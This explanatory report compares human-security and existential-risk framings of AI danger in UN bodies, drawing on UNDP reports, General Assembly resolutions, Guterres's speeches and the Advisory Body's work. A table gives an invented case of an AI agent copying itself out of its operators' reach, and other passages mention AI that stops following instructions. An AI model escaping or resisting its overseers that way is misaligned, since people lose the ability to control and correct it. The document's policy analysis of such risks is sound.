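# Human security and existential risk as competing framings in United Nations deliberations on AI

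## Human security, existential risk and the UN bodies that discuss AI

Human security and existential risk are two framings of danger that appear in United Nations (UN) deliberations on artificial intelligence (AI). A framing is a way of describing a problem that determines whose safety counts, which harms matter, over what period, and what remedy follows. Human security means protecting people, not only states, from threats to survival, livelihood and dignity. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. A delegate focused on human security may bring up a family that lost its welfare payments because of a faulty algorithm, while one focused on existential risk is more likely to ask whether people could still stop a very capable AI system that no longer followed instructions.

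The UN has no single forum for AI. The Secretary-General and the UN agencies publish their own analyses, the 193 members of the General Assembly adopt resolutions, and the 15 members of the Security Council hold meetings on AI and international peace. Two newer bodies deal only with civilian matters: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts the Assembly appointed in February 2026, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. All these bodies have limited agenda time and money, so it matters which harms people bring to them. Few UN texts on AI contain the terms "human security" or "existential risk", and telling the two framings apart requires careful definitions.

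### Human security in the 1994 report

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) set out the standard version of human security in its *Human Development Report 1994*. Writing just after the Cold War, UNDP complained that governments had long understood security as the defence of territory, the pursuit of national interests abroad or protection from nuclear war. It argued that most people have more immediate worries, such as whether they will have enough to eat, keep their job or be tortured by the police. When UNDP's field offices asked people around the world what made them feel secure, a shoe-mender in Thailand answered that it was having enough food for the children.

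UNDP's definition has two parts. Human security means safety from chronic threats such as hunger, disease and repression, and it means protection from sudden, hurtful disruptions to daily life. UNDP also used an older pair of phrases, "freedom from fear" and "freedom from want", which Gasper (2020) traces to Franklin Roosevelt's wartime speeches. In UNDP's view the UN's founders had given the two freedoms equal weight, and later practice had tilted towards fear. The 1994 report sorts the threats into seven components:

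- economic security: an assured basic income, usually from work and in the last resort from a public safety net
- food security: physical and economic access to basic food
- health security: protection from disease, and access to care
- environmental security: safe water, usable land, clean air and protection from disasters
- personal security: safety from physical violence, whether by the state, another country, a group or an individual
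- community security: the safety that people draw from belonging to a family or an ethnic group, and the safety of that group from attack
- political security: life in a society that honours basic human rights

UNDP deliberately contrasted this list with catastrophic threats. It wrote that the prospect of collective suicide by nuclear weapons "was always exaggerated", while the threat of global poverty was "real and persistent". In an earlier chapter, it distinguished the "loud emergencies" of global warming and ozone loss from the "silent emergencies" of polluted water and degraded land, and said that poor people were preoccupied only with the silent ones. The argument over present harms and rare disasters is therefore much older than AI governance.

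UNDP's 1994 definition of human security is broader than the debate around it suggests. It recognizes that people can lose their security in a slow, silent process or in an abrupt, loud emergency, and an AI disaster that killed millions would fall under several of its seven components. But nothing in the 1994 text justifies ranking a disaster highly because of a small chance that it would end humanity.

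Human security has seven components, so almost any grievance could become a security matter. The Commission on Human Security proposed a threshold in 2003. According to *Human Security*, a chapter in an open textbook from the Canadian university KPU, a threat must be both critical (severe) and pervasive (widespread) to count.

### What states agreed in 2012

Governments took 18 years to agree on a shared meaning of human security. Leaders at the 2005 World Summit promised to discuss and define the term, and in 2010 the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The resulting UN report offered a "common understanding" for states to consider. On 10 September 2012 the Assembly adopted *Follow-up to paragraph 143 on human security of the 2005 World Summit* (2012) as resolution 66/290. UN News (2012) reported that the resolution passed by consensus, that Jordan's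 representative introduced it, and that Jordan and Japan were its main sponsors.

In the resolution, states describe human security as an approach that helps them deal with "widespread and cross-cutting challenges to the survival, livelihood and dignity of their people". They kept the two freedoms, and they asked for responses that centre on people, fit the local context and aim at prevention. Then they wrote in the limits:

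- Human security does not involve the threat or use of force, or any coercive measure.
- It does not replace state security.
- It is distinct from the responsibility to protect, the 2005 doctrine under which outside states may act, through the Security Council, when a government fails to shield its population from atrocities.
- It respects sovereignty, territorial integrity and non-interference in domestic affairs.
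- Governments keep the primary role, and outsiders help on request.
- States take on no new legal obligations.

A United Nations press account of one General Assembly debate shows why limits were placed on the concept of human security. Several speakers were wary of the whole concept. Some wanted it to cover only development problems identified by the government concerned. Others feared that a loose common understanding, instead of a firm definition, would give powerful countries a licence to intervene.

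These limits carry over to AI. A government can vote for a text about AI and human security knowing that the agreed meaning gives nobody a right to inspect its data centres. A delegate who wants binding restrictions on AI has to find the legal basis elsewhere.

### Existential and catastrophic risk

The term "existential risk" comes from academic philosophy. In an interview for the University of Oxford's *We're all playing Russian roulette*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord credits it to a 2002 paper by Nick Bostrom, then a colleague. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) quotes Bostrom's fuller 2013 definition, which covers hazards that could bring intelligent life from Earth to an early end or cause the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its chances of a good future. Ord's shorter version defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential"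 and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction. *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, reproduces both definitions. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) distinguishes three outcomes: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form.

A risk counts as existential mainly because the harm would be permanent. A worldwide tyranny that humanity could never escape would qualify even if it killed nobody. A war that killed two billion people would instead be a catastrophic risk if the survivors could rebuild, because that term covers harm on a very large scale that humanity might survive. Catastrophic risk "lacks a sharp definition", according to the encyclopedia text that EPFL, a Swiss technical university, reproduces.

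Philosophers also still disagree about how to define existential risk, the more precise of the two terms. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves asks whether the definition should be based on lost potential or lost expected value, and whether to judge an event by its prospects at the time or by how things turned out. Suppose an event raises the chance of extinction from 1% to 30%, but humanity survives by luck. An expected-value definition that looks forward from the event would arguably count it as a catastrophe, while a definition based on what humanity actually lost would not.

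The UN was late to adopt this vocabulary. UNDP printed a seven-page piece by Ord in its 2020 Human Development Report. In a Future of Humanity Institute notice, Ord remarked that the UN had engaged more with individual dangers, such as nuclear and biological ones, than with existential risk as a whole. Secretary-General António Guterres called for an effort to better define extreme, catastrophic and existential risks, in a passage quoted in the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction's *Global Risk Dialogue*. He listed these risks together and did not distinguish between them as Ord does.

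### The framings compared on five points

The language of human security and that of existential risk can both make a political demand seem more urgent. This can lead to what scholars of international relations call securitisation, the process by which political actors persuade an audience to treat an issue as a security threat that justifies urgent or exceptional measures. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) point out in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that successful securitisation shows that the persuasion worked, not that the danger is real.

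*Existential Security* (Sears, 2020) was an early attempt to consider human security alongside the survival of humanity. Sears argued that human security and national security both have serious limitations against man-made threats to civilisation, and proposed a third framework focused on protecting humankind. Four of the five points below correspond to headings in that framework. The other is probability, on which the two framings differ most.

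| Point | Human security | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Whose safety | Individuals and communities, especially vulnerable people | Humanity as a whole, including future generations |
| Which harms | Hunger, disease, lost income, violence, repression | Extinction, unrecoverable collapse, unrecoverable dystopia |
| Time horizon | Now and the near future | Generations |
| Treatment of probability | Priority for harms that are already severe and widespread | A small probability can justify priority because the loss would be total |
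| Preferred remedy | Prevention, protection and empowerment, led by each government | Mutual restraint, resilience and stronger global institutions |

The entry for "humanity" has drawn the most criticism. Hobson and Corry object that treating humanity as a single group obscures how unequally people are exposed to extreme risks and how unequally they produce them. They draw on *Democratising Risk*, in which Cremer and Kemp (2021) call for the study of existential risk to become more diverse and its policy advice more democratic. A defender of the framing can correctly answer that nobody, rich or poor, would escape extinction. That answer is weaker for a collapse, which some countries would survive better than others, and it leaves open who decides on the precautions and who pays for them.

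The two framings differ less sharply on time than they appear to in the table. UNDP also cared about future generations in 1994, but it reached a different conclusion, that today's inequalities are not worth passing on and so justice to later generations starts with redistribution now.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish two logics that are often both called "security". A threat logic involves identifying an enemy and justifying exceptional action in the name of survival. A risk logic involves looking for the conditions that could lead to harm and responding with precaution and safety margins, within ordinary regulation. Warnings about human extinction can follow either logic, as can warnings about crime. Existential risk nevertheless has a reputation for leading to emergency powers, and Hobson and Corry cite a 2019 paper by Bostrom as the clearest case because its reasoning leads towards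 worldwide surveillance.

### State security and development

State security protects a government, its territory and its institutions, chiefly against other states, and its usual tools are armed forces, alliances and secrecy. Human security protects people, sometimes from the state itself, and UNDP listed torture by the state first among threats to personal security. Existential risk differs in scale because it concerns humanity as a whole. Sears warned that thinking in terms of national security could make existential threats worse. A government that fears falling behind a rival has a reason to build AI faster, whatever the shared danger.

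The two kinds of talk occur separately in practice, at least in the United States. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 25 statements on AI by US government bodies, technical organisations and news media. The code for militarisation coincided 18 times with "adversary" but never with "catastrophic", which coincided 41 times with "control". The sample is small and contains no UN texts, but it is a reason not to count every alarming sentence about AI and security as one about existential risk.

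Development is harder to separate from human security, and UN texts on AI use development terms more often than those of either framing. One such term is the AI divide, the gap between countries in access to AI and in the capacity to build, adapt, assess and govern it. Another is capacity-building, the training, infrastructure and institutional support that help countries use and govern AI. In 1994 UNDP wrote that human development widens people's choices, while human security lets people make those choices safely, with some confidence that today's opportunities will still exist tomorrow. The UN General Assembly partly blurred this distinction in resolution 66/290 by agreeing that advances in human security should contribute to sustainable development. A workable way to tell the two apart is to look for a threat. A call for cheaper computing power in poor countries is development language,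 but it becomes human security language when the drafters name a harm from which people need protection, such as lost livelihoods.

### A worked example

An example with invented figures illustrates the difference over probability. Harm A is certain to kill 50,000 people every year. Harm B has a probability p, each year, of killing all 8 billion people alive. B's expected deaths per year are p multiplied by 8 billion, which equals A's toll when p is 1 in 160,000 (50,000 divided by 8 billion).

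| Yearly probability of B | Expected deaths from B per year | Larger harm by expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 800 | A, by about 63 times |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 | A, by about 6 times |
| 1 in 160,000 | 50,000 | Equal |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | B, by 16 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8,000,000 | B, by 160 times |

The ranking depends on p, which cannot be estimated from past cases because the event has never happened. Averaging experts' estimates does not cancel out their disagreement, either. Suppose half of a panel puts p at 1 in 10,000 and the other half at 1 in 10 million. The average is close to 1 in 20,000, which gives about 400,000 expected deaths a year, eight times A's toll. The lower estimate has little effect on this result, and B ranks above A if the higher estimate is given a weight of just over 6%. Someone who accepts expected deaths as the measure will find this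 a good reason to take B seriously, while someone who doubts the method will see a ranking that depends on the most alarmed members of the panel.

If the count included the future lives that extinction would prevent, bringing the total loss to 800 billion lives instead of 8 billion, the break-even probability would fall to 1 in 16 million.

If p is exactly 1 in 160,000, expected deaths from A and B are equal. Over a century, A kills 5 million people. B has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of killing everyone in that time and otherwise kills no one. An analyst who starts from human security would also ask who is exposed now. If A's victims all come from a group of 2 million people, such as the residents of one region, each of them faces a 1 in 40 chance of dying from A this year, 4,000 times the chance of dying from B.

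A human security analyst would next ask what protects those 2 million people. The number of deaths a given sum of money can prevent depends on whether they have clinics, courts and a working safety net. An existential risk analyst can and should ask the same about B, because ranking harms by size does not show which remedies would work best. A treaty that halved p would save an expected 25,000 people a year, compared with 5,000 for a programme that cut A by a tenth, but auditors could confirm only the programme's result.

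### Explicit use and use by content

Since UN drafters seldom write either term, a search for keywords would miss most of the evidence. A text can stand in one of three relations to a framing:

- Explicit use: the drafters name the framing.
- Use by content: they do not name it, but what they write matches it on the five points of whose safety, which harms, time horizon, probability and remedy.
- No use: neither of these applies.

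UN texts are often brief, so a text can still match a framing by content if it omits one point, most often probability, but not if it contradicts the framing on a point. The same text may use both framings in different paragraphs.

Some invented sentences show how statements can be classified by content. "States should protect workers whom automated systems dismiss without appeal" counts as human security. "Humanity could permanently lose the ability to direct AI systems" counts as existential risk. "Developing countries need affordable access to AI" counts as neither. A reference to "catastrophic" harm does not by itself count as existential risk, since humanity might recover. A government that calls a rival's AI programme an "existential threat" to itself is talking about state security.

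UN drafters who use the term "existential risk" may not mean what philosophers mean by it. In the summary of *Existential risk and rapid technological change*, a study mainly about AI and biotechnology, UNDRR describes an existential risk as "the worst-case scenario at a global scale". This is looser than Ord's definition because a worst case may still leave survivors who can rebuild.

### What each kind of UN decision can do

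An expert report can present evidence, identify a danger and recommend a response, but it binds nobody, sometimes not even the agency that publishes it. UNDP attached a disclaimer to *The next frontier* (2020), the Human Development Report that carried Ord's piece, saying that the findings do not represent the official position of UNDP or of the governments on its Executive Board. Experts can therefore use terms that would not win a vote, and new vocabulary tends to enter the UN through them, as "human security" did in 1994.

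A General Assembly resolution records what governments can agree on. Each member has one vote, and under the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, a resolution on a subject such as AI is a recommendation to governments. It has more force inside the organisation, where the Assembly can create a body, set its mandate and instruct the Secretary-General. The Assembly did this for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, and in resolution 79/325 it confined both to the non-military domain. In resolution 66/290 the Assembly "agrees" on an understanding of human security, "invites" voluntary contributions and "requests" a report from the Secretary-General. Only the request created a duty, which fell on the Secretary-General. When a resolution is adopted by consensus, any state that feels strongly about a word can hold out against it, so a term may be missing because of one government's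 objection more than the general view.

A Security Council meeting produces speeches and a public record but does not by itself oblige anyone to act. Members may then agree a statement, which has political weight. A resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. It can bind every UN member, because states agree under Article 25 of the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. Once the Council determines that a threat to the peace exists, it can impose sanctions or authorise force. Securitisation could therefore have its greatest practical consequences in the Council, because a finding that some use of AI threatens international peace would allow it to use powers that no other UN body has.

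A budget decision determines whether a UN body has the staff to carry out its mandate. The Assembly approves the UN's regular budget and divides the cost among the members. The Charter obliges them to pay, and a state that falls two full years behind can lose its vote in the Assembly. The Secretariat may spend only what the Assembly approves, but a budget decision does not control how companies or governments build AI. The UN Trust Fund for Human Security depends on voluntary funding, which governments and foundations have no duty to provide. In 2012 the Assembly invited states to consider contributing to the fund and added that every project needs the consent of the state that receives it.

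## How the Secretary-General and UN agencies describe AI risk

New language on AI often appears in a speech or report by the Secretary-General before governments negotiate over it. The Secretary-General heads the Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff, and has no vote in the General Assembly or the Security Council, but can publish proposals, appoint advisers and address every government at once. António Guterres, who has held the post since 2017, told the Assembly in his first year that AI could dramatically affect labour markets, global security and "the very fabric of societies". He later said that only two other leaders mentioned AI at that session. In September 2026, 128 of the 194 speeches in the Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

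### Existential risk and AI in *Our Common Agenda*

Guterres wrote *Our Common Agenda* (2021), his plan for renewing international cooperation, during the COVID-19 pandemic. In it, he called for an effort to define extreme, catastrophic and existential risks. He proposed general remedies: a UN report on global risks every five years, a "Futures Lab" to improve forecasting, and an Emergency Platform, a set of procedures for bringing governments, agencies and companies together in a large enough crisis. The platform suits catastrophic risk better than existential risk, because people must survive the event to convene it.

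The Secretary-General dealt with AI mostly in another part of the report, where he proposed a Global Digital Compact, an agreement among governments on digital technology. He suggested that the compact promote the regulation of AI in line with shared values. This proposal did not depend on the idea that AI could end humanity. By 2021, his programme included both the language of existential risk and the subject of AI, but he had barely connected them.

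### The developers' warning in June 2023

Guterres's comparison of AI with nuclear war originated outside the UN. On 30 May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a press conference on 12 June, Guterres said that alarm over generative AI, which produces text and images, was loudest among its own developers. He said they had declared AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war and that the world had to take them seriously. This went a little further than the statement, which called for treating both risks as global priorities but did not claim that AI was as great a danger as nuclear war.

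Guterres attributed the warning of existential risk to other people, then cautioned that generative AI must not distract from the damage digital technology was already doing. The press conference was about online hatred and disinformation, and he spoke at greater length about present harms than about existential risk. The present harms he listed were conflict, threats to democracy, and damage to public health and climate action.

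The Secretary-General announced plans for an advisory body on AI and said he would favour an international AI agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, though only member states could create one. Such an agency would be much better suited to a danger on the scale of nuclear war than to hatred on social media.

### "Three existential threats"

By September 2026 Guterres was using the word "existential" himself. At a press conference on 16 September, he said that the world faced "three existential threats": runaway AI, the climate crisis and the deepening of inequalities, as quoted in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He devoted nearly half his remarks to AI, according to *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026), a UN News report reprinted by Global Issues.

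Guterres had given a similar list in an earlier speech on his priorities for the year. According to a news report reposted on group.lt, he named four ills that could at worst "upend our very existence": runaway conflicts, rampant inequalities, the climate crisis and out-of-control technology. His later list left out war and applied "runaway" to AI instead of conflicts.

This language is explicitly existential, but it fits the philosophers' definition poorly. Inequality can ruin lives and topple governments, but few would expect it to cause extinction. Guterres did not argue that inequality could become impossible to undo, which would arguably make it a case of Toby Ord's unrecoverable dystopia. He seems to have used "existential" to mean something like "of the highest importance".

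The harm the Secretary-General described from AI was catastrophic but less than existential. 财联社's *联合国秘书长警告AI风险* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, reports his warning that a race to the bottom on safety standards could one day lead to a huge global disaster. He gave no probability for it.

The Secretary-General's remedies came closer to the existential risk framing because they centred on mutual restraint. He said the countries with the strongest AI should exchange information and agree on common guardrails, and that governments needed a shared understanding of when more powerful systems would require stronger safeguards. He was sceptical of companies or countries pausing development alone, saying that voluntary pauses that were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" would not solve the problem and that slowing AI down when the risks grew too great would take "more than good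 intentions". He did not say who should verify a slowdown or what should trigger it. In November he asked for a global safety framework, again so that safeguards would keep pace with the technology, Emirates 24|7 reported in *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

### The agencies' people-centred line

UN agencies have mostly described AI risk through its effects on people's daily lives, and two of the main documents explicitly use the term "human security". UNDP returned to the concept in a 2022 special report, *New threats to human security in the Anthropocene*, which found that more than six in seven people worldwide had felt moderately or very insecure even before the pandemic. UNDP added solidarity to the established strategies of protection and empowerment, arguing that people in one country can no longer be secure while others are not. It treated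 digital technology as one of the newer threats, with examples including discriminatory automated decisions and unequal access to the benefits of innovation.

Guterres's 2024 report to the General Assembly on human security followed up the Assembly's 2012 resolution and dealt mainly with how governments and UN teams had applied the approach to problems such as poverty, conflict and climate change. AI was at most a side issue. So the Secretariat was already using an agreed people-centred vocabulary when AI became one of its main concerns, but it kept that vocabulary largely separate from its discussion of AI.

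UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025*, subtitled "People and possibilities in the age of AI", is harder to classify. It argued that AI's effects depend on people's choices, and called for economies in which AI complements workers, innovation directed at social needs, and investment in education and health. In UNDP's international survey, about half of respondents thought AI could automate their jobs, while six in ten expected it to improve their employment prospects. Most of the report uses the language of development. The passages on threats, such as lost work or algorithms that exclude people, count as human security by content, but they are not central to the argument.

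The UN human rights office describes AI risk in terms of legal rights, but its approach is closer to the human security framing. Its 2021 report *The right to privacy in the digital age* examined how governments and companies use AI in policing, public services, employment and the management of online information. The report describes harms that individuals already face and assigns governments the main duty to prevent them. In 2023 the office's B-Tech project, which works with technology companies, sorted the harms of generative AI by the human right each one affects.

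The UN human rights office proposed stronger remedies than any that states had accepted under human security. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, quote its 2021 advice that governments ban AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law and impose moratoriums on the sale and use of high-risk systems. States had insisted in the 2012 resolution that human security creates no new legal obligations, but the office did not need new ones because it could rely on treaties that governments had already ratified. Its work also shows that a call to halt some AI does not have to rest on fear of extinction. It wanted a moratorium on, for example, facial recognition in public spaces until governments could show that the technology respected privacy and did not discriminate.

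### Three speeches from 2026

Three appearances by Guterres within eleven weeks are a test of whether he kept the two framings apart, warning about humanity's future on some occasions and about jobs, children and inequality on others.

| | Geneva, 6 July | Shanghai, 17 July | New York, 16 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasion | First Global Dialogue on AI Governance | World AI Conference, hosted by China | Press conference before the Assembly's high-level week |
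| Leading concern | Speed, concentrated power, loss of truth | Inequality between countries | Development outrunning understanding of the risks |
| Leading request | Common safety tests and standards | Capacity-building | Coordinated guardrails |
| Calls AI an existential threat | No | No | Yes |

The Geneva speech, which the UN published as *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, contains both framings, although the terms "existential" and "human security" do not appear in it. Guterres warned that AI systems were acting with less and less human oversight, that some lines "once crossed, cannot be uncrossed", and that this might be the last generation able to set the terms on which humans and machines coexist. These warnings count as existential risk because they concern a permanent loss for all of humanity, even though he gave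 no probability and never mentioned extinction.

His practical requests were mostly about people alive now. Safety came first among his four priorities, and he asked for common baselines for frontier AI. But he spent about 70 words on testing and standards and more than 200 on children, covering chatbots that pose as friends or steer children towards self-harm, and sexual images made with AI. He proposed a child safety pledge under which companies would test any system a child can reach, block and report sexual images of children, and connect a child in distress to human help. His other priorities were human decision-making in justice, healthcare and policing; capacity-building for poorer countries; and disclosure of the energy and water that data centres use.

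In Shanghai eleven days later, Guterres reversed the order and put capacity-building before safety. His speech, *Technology that will shape the future of humanity* (2026), opens with the remark that AI could become one of humanity's greatest risks, but the risk he went on to describe was a wider gap in income, opportunity and security between North and South. He noted that a third of humanity was still offline. He had earlier requested frontier baselines, but now asked only for common approaches to testing, risk assessment and responsibility. He praised China's open-source strategy without mentioning that a dangerous capability is hard to withdraw once anyone can download the model. He spent longer on how AI could help poor countries develop than on what they need protection from.

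The change of order suggests that he adjusted the balance to his audience. It may also simply reflect the topics of the two events, since the conference was about partnership and development and the Dialogue was about governance.

In September the Secretary-General used both framings. He asked for guardrails that would make AI safe, transparent and accountable, "with human dignity at the centre", and in the next sentence named the three existential threats. Dignity is part of the understanding of human security that states agreed in 2012. He also said that the first responsibility of any government is to protect its citizens, including from AI, but that no government could do so alone.

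Guterres usually combines the two framings and varies the weight he gives each. He does not rank them in these speeches. He never suggests that a government short of money or inspectors should deal with frontier AI before child safety, or the reverse.

Guterres connects human security and existential risk through a concern about concentrated power. In January 2026, UN News reported, he said that a handful of companies must not control the algorithms that shape public life. On 1 July, in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), he concluded from the Scientific Panel's first report that the further AI advanced without shared rules, the less say governments and people would have. Opening the Assembly's debate on 22 September, he warned that humans were handing power to machines while governments were also losing power to corporations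 and individuals, according to Louis (2026), in *UN chief warns of humans handing power to machines*. This concern applies both to a worker dismissed by an algorithm and to a humanity that can no longer direct its machines, since both have lost a say in what happens to them.

"Runaway AI" is ambiguous. It may mean loss of control, in which people can no longer stop an AI system, or an industry that grows faster than the law. In Geneva, Guterres had said that AI was advancing "at runaway speed". *UN chief warns about 'killer robots' amid AI debate* (Moyo, 2026) reports that in the September address he argued that the main threat was the lack of accountability and oversight, more than the technology itself. That argument favours the second meaning, which is the milder claim because legislators can still catch up with an industry.

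### What the Secretary-General gains from using both

The speeches cannot prove a motive, but describing AI risk broadly had clear advantages for Guterres, who needed support from governments with very different stakes in AI. A few countries host the companies that build frontier AI and could join an agreement to slow it down. For most other members, a debate confined to loss of control would be about decisions made in other countries. Adding inequality, child safety and access to computing power gives these members something to ask for, and the Secretary-General depends on their votes in the General Assembly.

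Both framings also support including every country in AI governance, whether the concern is that AI could harm everyone or that it is leaving most countries behind. Guterres made the argument in both forms, each time in support of the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel. The UN has an obvious interest in that conclusion, which is a reason to examine the argument carefully, though not to reject it.

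The approach has drawbacks. A government can endorse the part it likes and ignore the rest. Stronger language also does not guarantee support from the countries that matter most for frontier AI. Two days before Guterres spoke of existential threats, President Trump said that the United States already had adequate guardrails, according to 财联社. Guterres also called three very different problems existential, which made the word less useful for singling out the risk of extinction.

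### The selection of the next Secretary-General

Guterres's second term ends on 31 December 2026, and governments still had not chosen a successor on 4 December. The Security Council was considering eight candidates, according to Arab News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). Under the Charter, the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Council's recommendation, and any of the five permanent members can veto a candidate (United Nations, *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General*). The Charter does not state what happens if the Council cannot agree (Massoud, *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?*, 2026).

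Six candidates appeared together at a UN town hall in July, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Will Be the Next UN Secretary-General?*. María Fernanda Espinosa, Macky Sall and Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett were among them. The other three, Michelle Bachelet, Rebeca Grynspan and Rafael Grossi, have a record on AI from running UN bodies:

- Bachelet, a former president of Chile, was High Commissioner for Human Rights in 2021 and led the work on the report that recommended bans and moratoriums. This is the most specific position on AI harms that any of the three has taken, and it is close to human security by content.
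- Grynspan led the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, when it warned in 2025 that AI could affect 40% of jobs worldwide and that its benefits might stay in a few countries. She called for international cooperation that puts people ahead of technology.
- Grossi heads the IAEA, the agency that Guterres suggested in 2023 as a model for AI. His own remarks on AI have largely concerned nuclear power as a source of electricity for data centres.

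Hickok and colleagues at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, argue that the choice of the next Secretary-General is critical for AI governance because that person will have to carry forward the initiatives Guterres announced in Geneva. Several of these, including the child safety pledge and the disclosure of data centres' environmental costs, depend on companies' willingness to cooperate, and a successor with other priorities could let them lapse without a vote by governments.

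## The advisory reports of 2023 to 2025

In October 2023 Guterres set up the advisory body on AI that he had announced in June. He gave it 12 months and, from more than 2,000 nominations, chose 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Governments nominated some of the candidates and a public call brought in others. Members served in a personal capacity.

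Both framings had advocates on the Advisory Body. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had spent years funding research on existential risk, while Abeba Birhane was known for exposing racist and sexist material in AI training data. The co-chairs were James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, and Carme Artigas, who came from the Spanish government. Microsoft and OpenAI staff were also members.

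Guterres wanted two reports from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. Its terms of reference, reprinted in the second report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), called for an analysis of options by the end of 2023, then a fuller report that could recommend the functions, form and timeline of a new international agency. Besides addressing risk, the members had to find ways for AI to speed up the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030, as the Council on Economic Policies' *Governing AI for Humanity* explains. This brief made the group likely to write more about development than about extinction.

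The Body published its interim report, about thirty pages long, on 21 December 2023. The law professor Kaye (2024) pointed out in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* that this was only two months after the Body was formed. The final report followed in September 2024, after more than 250 written submissions and several expert sessions on particular subjects, which the members called "deep dives". It represents a majority consensus, so no member had to endorse every point.

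### Sorting risks by who is vulnerable

In both reports the members classified risks by who or what could suffer harm. They thought a complete list of AI risks "for all time" would be a fool's errand, because the technology and its uses change too quickly. The Advisory Body put its examples in the final report under four headings:

- individuals: dignity, physical and mental health, civil liberties, and access to education, jobs and housing
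- politics and society: discrimination against groups, effects on children, elections, trust in information, and national and international security
- economy: concentrated power, dependence on foreign technology, unstable financial systems, and both overuse and underuse of AI
- environment: heavy consumption of energy, water and minerals

Other classifications start from the technical cause of a harm or from its severity. Three invented cases show how much depends on the choice.

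| Case | By cause | By severity | By who is vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring program rejects applicants from a minority | Biased training data | Serious for each person, limited in scale | Minority applicants |
| Terrorists use AI to design a pathogen | Deliberate misuse | Possibly catastrophic | Everyone, above all people without good health care |
| An AI agent copies itself out of its operators' reach | Loss of control | Anything from trivial to existential | Nobody in particular |

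An engineer would probably find it most useful to sort risks by cause, because this identifies what needs fixing. An emergency planner with a small budget would want them sorted by severity. The members argued that starting from vulnerability shifts attention from what the risk is to who is at risk, where, and who should answer for it. They applied this approach to children and requested specific measures, such as child impact assessments and a ban on using children as subjects of AI experiments.

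The method works less well for the third case, because a danger that threatens everyone alike does not fit easily in a list of vulnerable groups. The four headings have no entry for humanity as a whole or for people not yet born. "Loss of human autonomy" appears among harms to individuals, alongside manipulation and surveillance. The content of the classification therefore matches the human security framing.

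### Where existential risk appears

The Advisory Body's interim report mentioned existential risk in its discussion of risks. The Global Priorities Institute's *Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity*, by seventeen researchers including Toby Ord, notes that the interim report presented the threat as something other people worry about, called it only possible, and added that experts disagree about whether to assess such threats at all.

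In the final report, the members moved existential risk from the risk chapter to their closing reflections on institutions. They wrote that their consultations had included people who expected boundless benefits and others wary of "division and unemployment, and even extinction". A footnote cites the one-sentence statement on extinction from May 2023. The members did not adopt the existential-risk framing. They said that they did not know which future was more likely and had concentrated on near-term opportunities and risks.

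### The Risk Global Pulse Check

At the members' request, the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy asked other experts about their fears in an online poll, the AI Risk Global Pulse Check, which ran from 13 to 25 May 2024. Staff invited people from their own and the members' networks, including participants in the deep dives, and kept inviting more people from regions with few replies.

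The poll drew 348 respondents from 68 countries. Half were nationals of countries in the Western European and Others Group, a UN voting group that includes the United States, Canada and Australia. Africans made up 19% of the sample, people from Asia and the Pacific 18%, Latin Americans and Caribbeans 9%, and Eastern Europeans 4%. The respondents included 191 men, 155 women and two non-binary people. Just over a third said they had technical expertise in training or developing AI.

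Respondents rated their concern that harm from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread over the next 18 months, on a scale from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned). Overall, 71% chose 4 or 5. Respondents then rated 14 kinds of harm separately.

| Harm | Concerned or very concerned | Average, Western group | Average, other regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to information (such as disinformation) | 78% | 4.28 | 4.13 |
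| Use by states in armed conflict | 75% | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Inequality from concentrated control of AI | 74% | 4.06 | 4.14 |
| Malicious use by non-state actors | 72% | 4.00 | 4.05 |
| Discrimination | 67% | 3.79 | 3.98 |
| State use that harms individuals | 65% | 3.80 | 3.85 |
| Human rights violations | 61% | 3.70 | 3.86 |
| Corporate use that harms customers | 61% | 3.54 | 3.83 |
| Wrong information in critical fields | 58% | 3.53 | 3.88 |
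| Environmental harm | 55% | 3.51 | 3.57 |
| Violation of intellectual property | 54% | 3.49 | 3.62 |
| Harm to labour | 52% | 3.36 | 3.54 |
| Unintended autonomous actions | 42% | 2.95 | 3.28 |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% | 3.04 | 2.98 |

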